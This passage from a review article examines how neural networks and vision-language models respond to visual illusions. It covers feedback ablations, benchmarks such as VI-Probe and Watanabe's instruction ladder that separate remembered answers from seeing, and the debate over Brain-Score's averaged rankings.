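Setting λ to zero in the trained networks eliminated the illusion, while setting β to zero after the first step only weakened it. Setting α to zero hardly changed the classifications but made the illusory square stand out more in the reconstructions. A larger α weakened the illusion in both. This makes sense because the correction controlled by α pulls the activity back towards the actual image, which contains no square. As Pang and colleagues point out, a network without this correction is essentially an ordinary feedback network, so the illusion may not need the full predictive coding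 scheme.

A trained network can rely on a component that it could have learned to do without. To check for this, the researchers also trained networks from scratch, each missing one component, so that the networks could learn to compensate. The results were largely the same, and networks trained without feedback did not show the illusion. This is stronger evidence than silencing feedback after training, but it still comes from a single network design.

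Feedback alone was not enough, because the training images also mattered. Networks trained only on shapes, not photographs, responded similarly to inward and outward notches.

The researchers also added feedback to an 11-layer classifier, and its reconstructions showed the illusory brightness for a time before it faded. Removing the feedback eliminated the effect, but here that was nearly inevitable because they had already set α to zero. Without feedback, the network's activity stayed constant, so no illusion could develop.

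### Illusory shapes without feedback

Salvatella and colleagues found illusory shapes in networks that have no feedback. Their networks begin with a backbone that compresses the image in stages, so that later stages represent more about what is present and less about where it is. Further layers, which the researchers call the top-down pathway, then expand the output of the last stage back towards full resolution. Lateral connections carry detail from each stage of compression to the matching stage of expansion. Both the top-down and the lateral connections run only forwards, so their names are analogies with the brain.

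Starting with a backbone already trained on photographs, the researchers trained the networks on 12,000 images of coloured geometric shapes, some partly hiding others. The full network learned to outline the visible part of each shape, judge whether another shape covered it, and outline the whole shape including any hidden part (amodal completion). Other versions learned fewer tasks or lacked one kind of connection. No training image contained an illusory shape. The table shows how many of 9,877 illusory shapes each network detected, with the backbone either fixed or free to change during this training.

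| Network | Backbone retrained | Backbone frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 27.8% | 61.75% |
| Visible outlines and occlusion only | 13.3% | 52.7% |
| Visible outlines only | 16.2% | 56.6% |
| Full network without lateral connections | 15.7% | 60.6%* |
| Full network without top-down connections | 3.3% | 52.2%* |

*In these two cases the researchers froze only the compressing layers, so the remaining connections could adapt. The full network detected 60.0 per cent under the same conditions.

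With the backbone retrained, every network detected between 95 and 97 per cent of real shapes, so the changes affected the detection of illusory shapes far more than that of real ones. Removing top-down connections had the largest effect, but the network still detected a few illusory shapes, so none of the parts was strictly necessary for detecting them.

Learning amodal completion clearly helped and learning to judge occlusion did not, but part of this difference came from the training labels. The full network was trained with boxes around whole shapes, and the two simpler versions with boxes around only the visible parts. When all three used whole-shape boxes, the network that learned only visible outlines detected 18.1 per cent of illusory shapes, and the one that also learned occlusion detected 20.9 per cent. Learning occlusion now helped slightly instead of hurting, though amodal completion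 still had an advantage of about 7 percentage points over it.

The averages also hide large differences between shapes. The full network found 62 per cent of illusory hexagons but only 5 per cent of triangles and 4 per cent of squares. Removing lateral connections cut detection of hexagons to 21 per cent but slightly raised detection of circles, from 37 to 41 per cent. Lateral connections therefore help the network detect some illusory shapes but not others. The low figure for squares makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Pang and colleagues, who tested only squares and found almost no illusion without feedback.

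Freezing the backbone more than doubled the full network's detection rate, perhaps because the network kept more of what it had learned from photographs. Freezing also changed the apparent role of the connections. With the compressing layers frozen, removing lateral connections did not significantly change the detection of illusory shapes, although it reduced the detection of real shapes from 92 to 83 per cent. Removing top-down connections lowered detection by only 8 percentage points. How much a part contributes can therefore depend on the network's training as well as its wiring.

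No network outlined an illusory shape in the study's control images, but this may be because the edges of the crosses were too short, rather than because the networks treated the crosses as complete objects. The edges covered only 20 to 40 per cent of the would-be outline, compared with 70 to 90 per cent in the illusion images. When the researchers gave the frozen network illusory shapes with edges as short as those in the controls, it found only 6.4 per cent of them, and none of 300 squares. Salvatella and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that crosses with longer edges might not be a satisfactory control, because it is unclear whether people would still see no illusory shape.

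### Signals that do not reach the output

A part can also affect activity inside a network without changing what the network produces. Ranka and Chopra looked for such effects in nine models, six trained to remove noise from images and three trained to classify them. They used 35 colour illusions, each with two regions that are identical but look different to people. They measured how differently each layer responded to the two regions, then divided the average difference by how much it varied across images. The largest value in each model was between 0.57 and 0.98 for the noise-removing models and between 0.21 and 0.49 for the classifiers.

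Ranka and Chopra conclude that learning to remove noise matters more than a network's architecture. But the gap between noise-removing models and classifiers is much smaller when they receive the same input. On clean images, the main noise-removing model peaked at 0.47 and one of the classifiers at 0.44. The scores also don't record the direction of the difference, so they show that the surroundings affect the network, but not whether the effect goes in the same direction as in humans.

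The researchers then silenced some of the channels in a noise-removing network trained on photographs of churches. A channel is a group of units that apply the same filter across the image. The researchers chose the 140 channels, out of 512 in a middle layer, that responded most differently to the two regions. Silencing them reduced the difference at a later layer by 43.8 per cent, compared with an average of 4.7 per cent over 500 random choices of 140 channels.

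The 43.8 per cent reduction is probably too high, because the researchers chose the channels and tested them on the same 35 images. When they held out each image in turn and chose the channels using the other 34, the median reduction was 21.8 per cent. Nearly all random choices of channels gave results between a 21 per cent increase and a 28 per cent reduction, so 21.8 per cent is not unusually large. But 32 of the 35 held-out images did show a reduction, which suggests that the effect is real. The researchers picked these channels because they carried the difference, and then measured the difference a short way downstream. The ablation therefore shows that the signal passes from one layer to another, but it does not identify the operation that creates the signal.

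They found no corresponding change in the output image. When they copied activity from an illusion image into four models' processing of a matched image without the illusion, the brightness of the two regions did not measurably shift. They call such signals "perceptual phantoms".

The version of the test with a single step of noise removal provides weak evidence. When the researchers checked it by injecting a strong artificial brightness signal, the output did not change either, so this version would have found nothing even if the illusion signal could affect the picture. Changing the channels while the network processed the illusion image itself was more informative. Amplifying their activity up to threefold had no consistent effect on the difference between the regions.

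The chosen channels do affect the output, however. At low noise levels, silencing the 140 channels in the middle layer changed the picture as a whole by about 20 per cent more than silencing random channels did. At the later layer, silencing the chosen channels changed it 9 to 14 per cent less than silencing random ones. These changes were tiny, and they did not consistently move the two regions in the direction of the illusion.

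The untrained networks are another reason for caution, because their responses followed an illusion's strength, though in inconsistent directions. In a separate test on the colour illusions, one of five untrained copies of a transformer-based model scored 0.74, slightly above the trained model's 0.71, while the other four scored between 0.10 and 0.42. A strong internal signal can therefore arise without training.

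If the main result holds for more images, tests that measure only a network's output can miss illusion-related signals, because a bias inside the network may not reach the output. A researcher who silences parts of the network and measures only the output will also overlook parts that affect only internal activity.

But human illusions affect what people say and do, so a biased signal that never affects the network's output would be a poor explanation of them. Researchers should measure both the internal signal and the output after each intervention, and say which one their hypothesis is about.

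### From networks to brains

If a network needs a certain part to produce an illusion, researchers can hypothesize that people may need a corresponding part of the brain to see it. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) argue that networks are valuable mainly as a source of such hypotheses, which can guide experiments to identify plausible circuits in the brain. To test the hypothesis, researchers have to change the corresponding part of a brain and check, as they would in a network, that ordinary vision still works.

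Salvatella and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Pak and colleagues, which found that top-down feedback controls the response to illusory contours in the primary visual cortex of mice. They also cite evidence that lateral interactions within early visual areas contribute. The feedback findings fit those of Pang and colleagues well. They are less relevant to the networks of Salvatella and colleagues, whose top-down layers run forwards and have no obvious counterpart in cortical feedback. Cell activity in mice is also only indirect evidence of what people see.

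The circuit proposed by Mély and colleagues predicts more specifically that the tilt illusion should weaken or even reverse if researchers could block the long-range inhibition in an animal trained to report angles. The animal's judgements of a patch without a background should stay accurate. In the invented example, removing the inhibition but keeping the excitation changes a shift of 1.6 degrees away from the 20-degree background into a shift of 0.5 degrees towards it. Experiments on γ-Net cannot replace the animal experiment, because γ-Net's designers built the circuit into it.

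Researchers also have to rule out other explanations of the tilt illusion, and Biscione and colleagues note that a wide variety have been proposed. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources*, measured people's judgements and brain activity while they looked at striped patches. Both measures indicated that a striped background makes the visual system encode angles close to its own more precisely, and the researchers attribute the illusion to this change. Their account may be compatible with the circuit, since it describes how precisely the brain encodes angles, while the circuit describes connections between cells. Researchers could start by checking whether the circuit and γ-Net also encode angles near the background's more precisely. If they don't, they reproduce the human error without the change in precision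 that accompanies it in people, and there would be less reason to look for their parts in the brain.

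## When the answer may come from memory: vision-language models

Outside researchers usually can't silence parts of the best-known VLMs, because the companies that built them only let outsiders submit images and questions and read the answers. Most of the evidence about illusions in these models therefore comes from their verbal answers. A VLM whose answers match human vision may be repeating something it learned from text, an explanation that doesn't apply to networks trained only on pictures. The Müller-Lyer figure appears in many textbooks and web pages, usually with a sentence saying that one line looks longer although the two are equal. A VLM trained on such pages could recognise the figure and repeat either half of that sentence without comparing the lines.

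Models can answer some questions without seeing the picture. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Believing?*, gave multiple-choice questions about illusions to GPT-4 Turbo with its vision switched off. It answered 88 per cent of the questions about motion illusions correctly, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing, probably because it's easy to guess that a still image isn't really moving.

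### Which answer counts as correct

Researchers also disagree about which answer a model should give. In *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) counted the human answer as a success. In one test, they showed models two identical objects on their own and then in an illusion figure. A human-like model calls the objects the same when they are alone and different in the figure. If a model called them different even when they were alone, as the 2023 models often did, the researchers excluded that case because the model had failed the basic comparison. Larger models tended to give more human-like answers. They may see more like people do, but they probably also remember more of what people have written about illusions.

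Hou and colleagues instead count the physically accurate answer as correct, as does the older benchmark IllusionVQA. A model that gives the answer that the Müller-Lyer lines differ in length would therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. A model could score high on either kind from memory, since the training text contains both answers.

*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity with two questions about each figure, such as which circle is bigger and which appears bigger. Four models answered the questions, and 52 people answered them for a selection of the figures. The most common human answers to both questions were correct for 62.5 per cent of the illusions. GPT-4o was correct on both for 75 per cent and Claude 3.5 for 61 per cent. People did worse than the models mainly on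 colour illusions, where they often misjudged the actual colours. On these results alone, GPT-4o seemed to understand illusions better than people do.

### Figures that only look like illusions

A model that relies on memory should make mistakes when a figure resembles a famous illusion but lacks the effect. In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) drew such figures for ten illusions. In the Müller-Lyer version, one line really was much longer than the other. An ordinary duck replaced the drawing that can look like either a duck or a rabbit. Ullman made these figures the main test, and notes that an earlier benchmark, HallusionBench, had included similar ones as controls for its illusions.

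The three leading models of the eight tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini, recognised the real illusions but also treated most of the lookalikes as illusions. They treated nearly all the lookalikes as illusions when the question began "In the following visual illusion". They also described as illusions some plain images that Ullman had drawn only to check that the models could make simple comparisons. The other five models did poorly in general, so their answers provide little evidence about memory.

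Ullman's test was small, with one lookalike per illusion and no human participants. Shinozaki and colleagues ran a larger version in which people got every lookalike right. The researchers assessed each model only on lookalikes of illusions for which it had answered both questions correctly. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 14 per cent of these lookalikes, and Claude 3.5 for none. A typical answer was that the left circle appears bigger but the two are actually the same size. That is true of the Ebbinghaus illusion, but in this picture the left circle was bigger.

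Memory doesn't explain all of these mistakes. When the researchers removed the inducers from the lookalikes, GPT-4o got 52 per cent right, as one would expect if the inducers had triggered a remembered answer. But Claude 3.5 got only 12 per cent right, even though these images no longer resembled an illusion. It may have tended to call similar shapes equal. Without testing the images with no inducers, the researchers could easily have attributed all of its errors to memory.

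### VI-Probe

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces VI-Probe, a much larger test of this kind. It covers 27 figures, some of them variants of the same illusion. The researchers released it in January 2026 and tested 15 models from 2025.

In most of the original figures, the two targets are equal, while the altered figures contain a real difference at one of ten levels of strength. Each original and altered figure has a matched control without the inducers. The researchers asked about every image twice, once whether the targets were the same and once whether they were different. They counted a model as correct on an image only if both answers were right, so it couldn't score well by always saying yes.

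GPT-5 was correct on 91.72 per cent of the original illusions but only 4.45 per cent of the altered ones. On the controls, its accuracy fell from 96.55 to 52.24 per cent. Sun and colleagues compare the two falls with a ratio:

R = |accuracy on original illusions − accuracy on altered illusions| ÷ |accuracy on original controls − accuracy on altered controls|

(They also add 0.001 to the denominator so that it can't be zero.) For GPT-5:

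R = (91.72 − 4.45) ÷ (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 ÷ 44.31 = 1.97

The fall was about twice as large when the inducers were present. But GPT-5 also missed nearly half of the differences in the controls, so the illusion figures explain only part of its failure.

The table shows results for seven of the models, along with the researchers' interpretation. Accuracies are percentages.

| Model | Original illusions | Altered illusions | Original controls | Altered controls | R | Interpretation |
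|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7 | 4.5 | 96.6 | 52.2 | 1.97 | memory overrides vision |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5 | 20.9 | 92.1 | 50.2 | 1.30 | memory overrides vision |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9 | 27.6 | 89.0 | 49.2 | 1.01 | memory and vision compete |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.9 | 15.6 | 89.3 | 24.2 | 0.96 | weak visual processing |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 50.7 | 83.8 | 61.6 | 0.23 | vision comes first |
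| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4 | 14.1 | 74.5 | 10.7 | 0.13 | weak visual processing |
| GPT-5 Nano | 46.2 | 47.4 | 55.9 | 66.1 | 0.12 | weak visual processing |

### Can behaviour reveal the cause?

R can't support these interpretations by itself. If a model always said that the targets were the same, it would score 100 per cent on the original illusions and controls with equal targets and 0 per cent on their altered versions, so its R would be 1. This model would use neither memory nor vision, yet Sun and colleagues interpret a value near 1 as competition between the two. Claude Opus 4.1 does better than this model, since it noticed about half of the differences in the controls, but its R is almost the same as that of Qwen3-VL-32B, whose results the researchers explain differently. GPT-5 Nano and Qwen2.5-VL-3B also have nearly equal R values, although one did better on the altered controls than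 on the original ones and the other failed on almost all of the altered controls.

R also doesn't show why the inducers made the task harder. They may have led GPT-5 to recall a famous figure, or they may have interfered with its comparison of the targets, as they do in people. Sun and colleagues therefore use several other tests.

One test varied the strength of the alteration. As it increased, GPT-5's accuracy on the altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 22 to 40 per cent. Many models still answered incorrectly at strengths where people detected about 95 per cent of the changes. These results fit the view that GPT-5 was ignoring the difference, but the curves are weak evidence about the cause until someone explains the results on the controls. There, the accuracy of both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 fell from about 70 per cent to 20 or 25 per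 cent as the alteration became stronger. If a stronger alteration means a larger difference, they should have improved.

In a more convincing test, the researchers showed models only the inducers. For the Müller-Lyer figure, they showed the fins without the lines and asked whether the two black lines were of equal length. GPT-5 consistently answered that they were. It may have compared the gaps between the fins, but it seems more likely to have remembered the answer. For the Ebbinghaus figure without its central circles, GPT-5 again gave the usual answer, while the three Claude models did not. This test probably provides the study's best evidence of memory, though the researchers report detailed results for only these two illusions.

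Sun and colleagues also told the models to disregard prior knowledge and judge only what was visible. On illusions of size and length, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered figures from 2 to 66 per cent but lowered it on the originals from 98 to 14 per cent. They conclude that GPT-5 could detect the differences once the instruction suppressed its memory. But the average of the two accuracies fell from 50 to 40 per cent, so GPT-5 did not get better at distinguishing equal targets from unequal ones. Its answers seem to have mostly switched from "same" to "different".

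With the same instruction, GPT-5 still correctly answered "same" for all the original controls, so the instruction may have changed how it interpreted the question. A person who judges the original Müller-Lyer lines purely by eye will also say that they differ. If GPT-5 was reporting how the lines looked, or how people usually say they look, then the scoring counted a human-like answer as a mistake. Separate questions about actual and apparent length, like those of Shinozaki and colleagues, would have helped to show which one GPT-5 was reporting.

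The explanation for the Qwen models has a different problem. "Weak visual processing" is too vague to distinguish a failure of vision from a later failure to use visual information in answering. The internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-72B clearly separated images with alterations of different strengths, which Sun and colleagues present as a check on their images, yet the model was correct on only 24 per cent of the altered controls. Information about the alteration was evidently present inside the model, so its vision may be adequate and the failure may come later. There was a similar gap in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, where the decoders located the correct dot from the model's internal activity even though its answers did not reflect that information.

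### Newer models and less familiar pictures

At least one newer model had the same problem. In *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on original and altered illusions for a competition. On a sample of 63 images, it scored 62.75 per cent without help. A model that always answered that nothing differed would have scored about 50 per cent.

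The researchers then edited the images, for instance by isolating the targets or adding reference lines. These edits, special prompts and a majority vote over five answers together raised the score on the sample to 98.41 per cent. The system scored 90.48 per cent on the full set of 630 images. This is a useful engineering result, but it doesn't show why the model had failed, because removing the inducers should help whether they trigger a memory or disturb a visual comparison. Some of the prompts also gave the model a rule for answering, such as calling the Müller-Lyer lines equal unless the difference was dramatic.

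Researchers can also try to keep models from answering from memory by using unfamiliar images. For *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 photographs of real scenes, including a van with a grey convertible painted on its side. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 61 per cent of the questions about the photographs, and GPT-5.5 answered 59 per cent. When the researchers asked models only to describe the photographs, about 30 to 60 per cent of the descriptions supported neither the illusion nor the truth, often because they left out the misleading part of the scene.

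These photographs are less familiar than the Müller-Lyer figure, but the researchers found them by searching for "optical illusions in the real world", so the models may have learned from the same pages. Without a matched control for each photograph, we also can't tell whether a wrong answer comes from the illusion or from difficulty with the scene. New drawings are safer because researchers can change the inducers and keep the rest of the image the same.

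### Watanabe's instruction ladder

In the November 2026 study, Watanabe tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without extended reasoning, on 300 new drawings. The drawings show each of the 25 illusions in three versions: the normal figure, one with the inducers reversed, and a control without inducers. The four drawings of each version differ in colour, size and position.

Watanabe asked about each image at eight levels of instruction:

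1. The model receives a false statement about the targets, and the question is how they look.
2. The question is how the targets look, with no other information.
3. The prompt also warns the model not to be fooled by appearances.
4. The question is about the physical fact.
5. The prompt says that the picture is an illusion, and the question is again how it looks.
6. The prompt also gives the kind of illusion.
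7. The prompt gives the illusion's name.
8. The prompt gives the true answer, and the question is how the picture looks even so.

Each level had three wordings, and every model answered each wording 16 times. With four model settings, this produced 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 × 4 = 460,800 answers.

For 13 illusions, the model had to choose between two sides or directions, such as the top and bottom lines. Watanabe measured these with a number called D:

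D = answers that name the illusion side ÷ all answers that name a side

Answers of "same" don't count towards D. Suppose a model sees 100 normal figures, in which the top line should look longer, and 100 reversed figures, in which the bottom line should. If it always answers "top", it names the illusion side only in the normal figures, so D is 100 ÷ 200, or 0.5. If it names the illusion side in 90 figures of each kind, D is 180 ÷ 200, or 0.9. A value above 0.5 therefore shows that the answers depend on the inducers and not just on a preference for the word "top".

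The other 12 illusions had yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pattern seems to move. For these, Watanabe calculated a stimulus effect:

stimulus effect = share of illusion answers on illusion images − share of illusion answers on controls

If a model classifies 95 per cent of the illusion images and 15 per cent of the controls as moving, the stimulus effect is 0.80. The effect is zero if it classifies 95 per cent of both as moving, although a test without controls would have recorded a 95 per cent match with people.

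### Answers that followed the picture

The models still gave illusory answers about appearance after receiving information about the illusion. After learning the true answer, Sonnet with extended reasoning had an average D of 0.85, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.74 to 0.96. Watanabe called an illusion stimulus-driven if its D or stimulus effect was reliably above the value expected if the inducers had no influence. By this standard, 16 of the 25 illusions were stimulus-driven for Sonnet with extended reasoning and 13 without. For Haiku, the numbers were 14 with extended reasoning and 6 without.

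The Müller-Lyer figure gave a D of 1.00 for Sonnet, so every answer that named a side followed the fins. The Ponzo figure is also famous, but it gave a D of about 0.5, so a figure's fame doesn't determine whether the model's answers follow its inducers.

The false statements provide further evidence that the picture affected the answers. Watanabe told the models that the target on the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger, then asked which looked larger. When Sonnet named a side, it usually named the illusion side. On controls, where the false statement referred to a random side, Sonnet named the stated side 84 per cent of the time. The inducers therefore had more effect on its answers than a statement it otherwise tended to follow.

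### Answers that followed the figure's name

For five figures, however, the models gave the illusory answer for the controls as well. In the control for the Kanizsa triangle, the notches faced outward, but the models still reported a triangle 90 to 100 per cent of the time. Sonnet reported one more often in the controls than in the real illusion. The models also reported a spiral in the control for the Fraser spiral, a set of circles whose twisted pattern makes them look like a spiral. They reported motion in the controls for the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern, two still images that seem to move.

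In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models responded. This is fairly direct evidence of recall, although such summaries may omit some influences on the answer.

The fifth figure was the Rotating Snakes. In all four settings, the answer was nearly always that the control rotated, although people don't see it move. Haiku tended to give the same direction whatever the picture, so its answers did not depend on the order of light and dark elements. But Sonnet with extended reasoning almost always gave the direction that people see in both the normal and reversed figures (D = 0.99). Its answer that the control rotates probably came from memory, while its choice of direction in the illusion figures depended on the picture.

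### A remembered rule could still explain the answers

For the stimulus-driven illusions, Watanabe's controls make it unlikely that the models merely recognised a famous figure and repeated a fixed answer. The models must have extracted some information about the inducers from the picture, but they could have done this without misjudging the targets. A model might detect which line has outward fins and apply a remembered rule that people see such a line as longer, which would give a D of 1.00 for the Müller-Lyer figure. Sonnet could have inferred the direction of the Rotating Snakes from the order of the elements and a description of the illusion in its training text.

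The models answer differently about facts and appearances, which resembles how illusions persist in people who know the truth. Watanabe acknowledges that this difference may equally come from learned descriptions of how such figures look, and the data fit both explanations. The study also had no human participants, so we don't know how strong the illusion is in each new drawing.

The correct answers about physical facts are also ambiguous, because Sonnet may have compared the targets in the illusion figures correctly or may have remembered that the targets in such figures are equal. Some of Watanabe's controls contained real differences of 10 per cent, and all the settings except Haiku without extended reasoning found them at least 99 per cent of the time. But no image combined a deliberate real difference with the inducers, a combination on which GPT-5 failed in VI-Probe and GPT-4o failed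 in the earlier tests.

A better test would combine inducers of several strengths with real differences in both directions, and find the point of subjective equality at each strength. If the fins distort a model's estimate of length, this point should change smoothly with their length and angle. A remembered rule about which line looks longer doesn't predict where the point will be. Watanabe's published drawing program has settings for the length and angle of the fins, so other researchers could adapt it and show people the same images.

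## How existing benchmarks meet the criteria

Most existing benchmarks can show whether a network responds as people do, but few can show why. The table applies the criteria for a mechanism-linked benchmark to six tests, two of which do not involve illusions. One is Brain-Score, whose average summarises how well a network predicts brain recordings and choices in object recognition. The other is an experiment on one process, which makes it a useful comparison. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) tested how people and networks recognise objects from broken outlines.

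| Test | Hypothesis about the process | Rival separated | Controls | Graded strength | Human magnitudes | Results by condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-Score, average score | no | no | in some component tests | in some component tests | human and monkey responses | no |
| Contour experiment of Lonnqvist and colleagues | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scintillating grid test of Kraus and colleagues | no | one simple alternative | yes | shade of the discs only | no | illusion minus controls |
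| MindSet: Vision | in some experiments | in some experiments | yes | adjustable | no | yes |
| VI-Probe | yes | partly | yes | real difference only | detection of changes only | yes |
| Watanabe's instruction ladder | yes | partly | yes | no | no | yes |

Graded strengths and human magnitudes are usually optional. The other four features are essential, and none of the illusion tests fully includes all four. The feature they most often lack is a condition in which two explanations of the same illusion predict different responses.

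### How Brain-Score produces a score

Brain-Score began as Martin Schrimpf's doctoral project at MIT. Researchers upload a network, and the platform compares it with brain recordings and human choices from dozens of experimental datasets, according to MIT Quest for Intelligence's *Brain-Score* page. A typical comparison with brain recordings has five steps:

1. Experimenters record how cells in a monkey's visual cortex respond to a set of images.
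2. The network receives the same images, and the platform records the activity of its units.
3. For each cell, linear regression finds the weighted sum of unit activities that best fits the cell's responses.
4. The platform uses this weighted sum to predict the cell's responses to images left out of the fitting.
5. It compares the accuracy of the predictions with the noise ceiling, the best result that the reliability of the recordings allows.

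If a₁ to aₙ are the activities of the units in a layer, the prediction for one cell is:

predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The regression fits the weights w₁ to wₙ separately for each cell. Biscione and colleagues note that the network's score comes from the layer that explains the most variance. Other tests measure how well the network predicts the choices people or monkeys make when recognising objects. According to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), the platform reports a neural score, a behavioural score, an overall average and separate scores for the visual areas V1, V2, V4 and IT (the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of object recognition).

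The Brain-Score leaderboard ranks networks by their average score across all its benchmarks. The team's reason, given on Brain-Score's *Integrative Benchmarks* page, is that the best model of a domain should explain all the neural and behavioural data. Schrimpf and colleagues (2020) argued that pooling experiments from many laboratories would push researchers towards models of vision as a whole. This aim is sensible because a model built to fit one experiment may not fit the next. *Brain-Score*, the 2018 paper that introduced the platform, described the scoring system as "far from complete".

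### What the average leaves out

The main complaint against Brain-Score is that it averages over the conditions that experimenters set up. Bowers and colleagues give the example of a 2015 dataset by Majaj and colleagues, who showed two macaques thousands of images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. The objects varied systematically in size, position and orientation. Brain-Score combined the results for all of these images into one score per network, so one can't tell from the score how a change in size, for example, affects a network or a monkey.

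Their other example is more troubling because it comes from an experiment designed to test hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues compared photographs with line drawings of objects, among other conditions, to find out how much recognition depends on shape. Brain-Score again averaged over the conditions. Suppose one network's agreement with people is 0.9 for photographs and 0.3 for drawings, while another's is 0.6 for both. Both average 0.6, but only the first shows signs of relying on colour or texture.

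The manipulation still affects the total, because a network that handles drawings badly loses points, but you can't tell from the total where it lost them.

Averages can also hide disagreement between datasets. When Bowers and colleagues examined the leaderboard, scores on the two benchmarks for V1 (the primary visual cortex) had a correlation of only 0.42 across networks. One network scored 0.783 on the first, placing it in the top ten, but 0.245 on the second, placing it outside the top 110.

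A good prediction may also depend on something other than the objects. In the study of scene backgrounds mentioned earlier, *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) used the data from Majaj and colleagues and found that the backgrounds contributed "a good proportion" of the score for IT. Biscione and colleagues describe this result less cautiously. Unrelated backgrounds prevent a network from guessing an object's category from the scene, but the regression can still make good predictions because cells and units both respond to the scene.

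The flexibility of regression also makes the rankings harder to interpret. Bowers and colleagues cite a study by Elmoznino and Bonner, who found that networks predict brain responses better when their activity varies along more independent dimensions, whatever their design or training. A network could therefore rank higher because the regression has more dimensions to fit with, rather than because the network processes images as a brain does.

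### The defence of Brain-Score

DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, including Schrimpf, replied on behalf of the platform in *Let's move forward* (2023). They argue that a science of vision needs models that take images as input and an open, shared way to test them. They say that critics who deny that deep networks are the leading models should name a better one.

They also object to building a separate model for each psychological effect. Experiments with hand-made figures, they argue, restrict the images so much that the resulting hypotheses often cover "a near-zero fraction of image space". This is true of most illusion figures, but experimenters choose them because the hypotheses make different predictions about them. If local contrast and FLODOG predicted the same shades in a million photographs, those photographs would not help choose between them, while White's figure would. A wide range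 of images helps show how far a hypothesis extends, but is much less useful for deciding between hypotheses that make the same predictions for most of those images.

Their best argument is that the platform is compatible with controlled experiments. They say any pattern of behavioural data should be translatable into a benchmark, and they had already started on the experiments that Bowers and colleagues listed. In one of these, Baker and Elder showed people silhouettes of objects that were whole, cut in two, or reassembled with the top half mirrored. People recognised the mirrored version much less well than the whole one, while networks recognised both about equally well. On the new Brain-Score version, some networks came within the noise ceiling of the human data.

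This result is a reason to doubt that deep networks in general fail the test. It would be more convincing with separate scores for whole and mirrored silhouettes, because the original finding was about the difference between them. Other experiments were harder to convert, because two of the papers had tested networks without collecting human data, and three had human data, such as reaction times, that networks had no standard way to predict.

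In their reply, Bowers and colleagues name alternative models, including some that explain crowding or people's sensitivity to the relations between an object's parts. These models work only with simple drawings, so they would score poorly on Brain-Score or get no score at all. Bowers and colleagues regard the ability to process photographs as "a perk, not a barrier to entry". DiCarlo and colleagues are right that a complete model of vision must process photographs, but a model can correctly explain one effect long before anyone has a complete model.

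Golan and colleagues argue in their commentary that researchers need not choose between benchmarks and controlled experiments. They point out that controlled experiments inherit their designers' theoretical assumptions and may miss what makes real scenes difficult. Large sets of natural images avoid this but may fail to distinguish between mechanisms, because they weren't designed to. Golan and colleagues want models to account for both kinds of data. If models must account for both, a leaderboard should report the two kinds of results separately, because in a combined score, strong results on photographs can offset a failure on controlled images.

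### Rewarding tests that models fail

Brain-Score has since partly responded to its critics. Biscione and colleagues report that it now includes several tests with images from psychological experiments, three of which also appear in their own toolbox. In 2022 it held a competition for models, and in 2024 it held one for benchmarks on which the leading models fail. Brain-Score (2024) offered $10,000 in prizes, divided between behavioural tests and tests based on brain recordings. The benchmark with the lowest average score across all models would win in each group. In a comment on Error Statistics, Jeffrey Bowers mentions the competition as a possible sign of progress.

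The competition gave researchers a reason to publish failures, which is an improvement. But the rule favours tests that every model fails, and such tests can't distinguish between models. If networks with feedback passed a test and networks without it failed, the average score would be middling and the test would probably lose, although it would reveal more about the process than a test on which all of them scored near zero. The rule also doesn't require entrants to explain why the models fail.

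The contour experiment, by Schrimpf and others, comes much closer to meeting the criteria. The researchers say that existing benchmarks do not identify the specific points at which models fail, because they do not analyse performance under many controlled conditions. Since Schrimpf founded Brain-Score, this is close to a concession to Bowers and colleagues.

Contour integration is the process that joins separate pieces of an outline into a continuous shape. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) tested it in 50 people and 1,038 networks, using drawings of objects from 12 everyday categories, such as bananas and shovels. They broke up the drawings to different degrees. Some fragments were short lines that followed the outline, and others were dots, which have no direction.

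People recognised objects better from short lines than from dots, so the direction of the pieces mattered, not only how many were visible. Networks that also did better with lines tended to recognise more of the objects, and the advantage for lines grew with the amount of training data. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

These results favour contour integration over counting of pieces. They are less decisive against the possibility that a line is a better clue than a dot because it contains more local information, even if the visual system never joins it to its neighbours. Rotating each line away from the outline would test this, because the lines would keep their local detail but no longer join up. The researchers also went beyond correlations and trained networks to integrate contours, and these networks came to rely heavily on shape.

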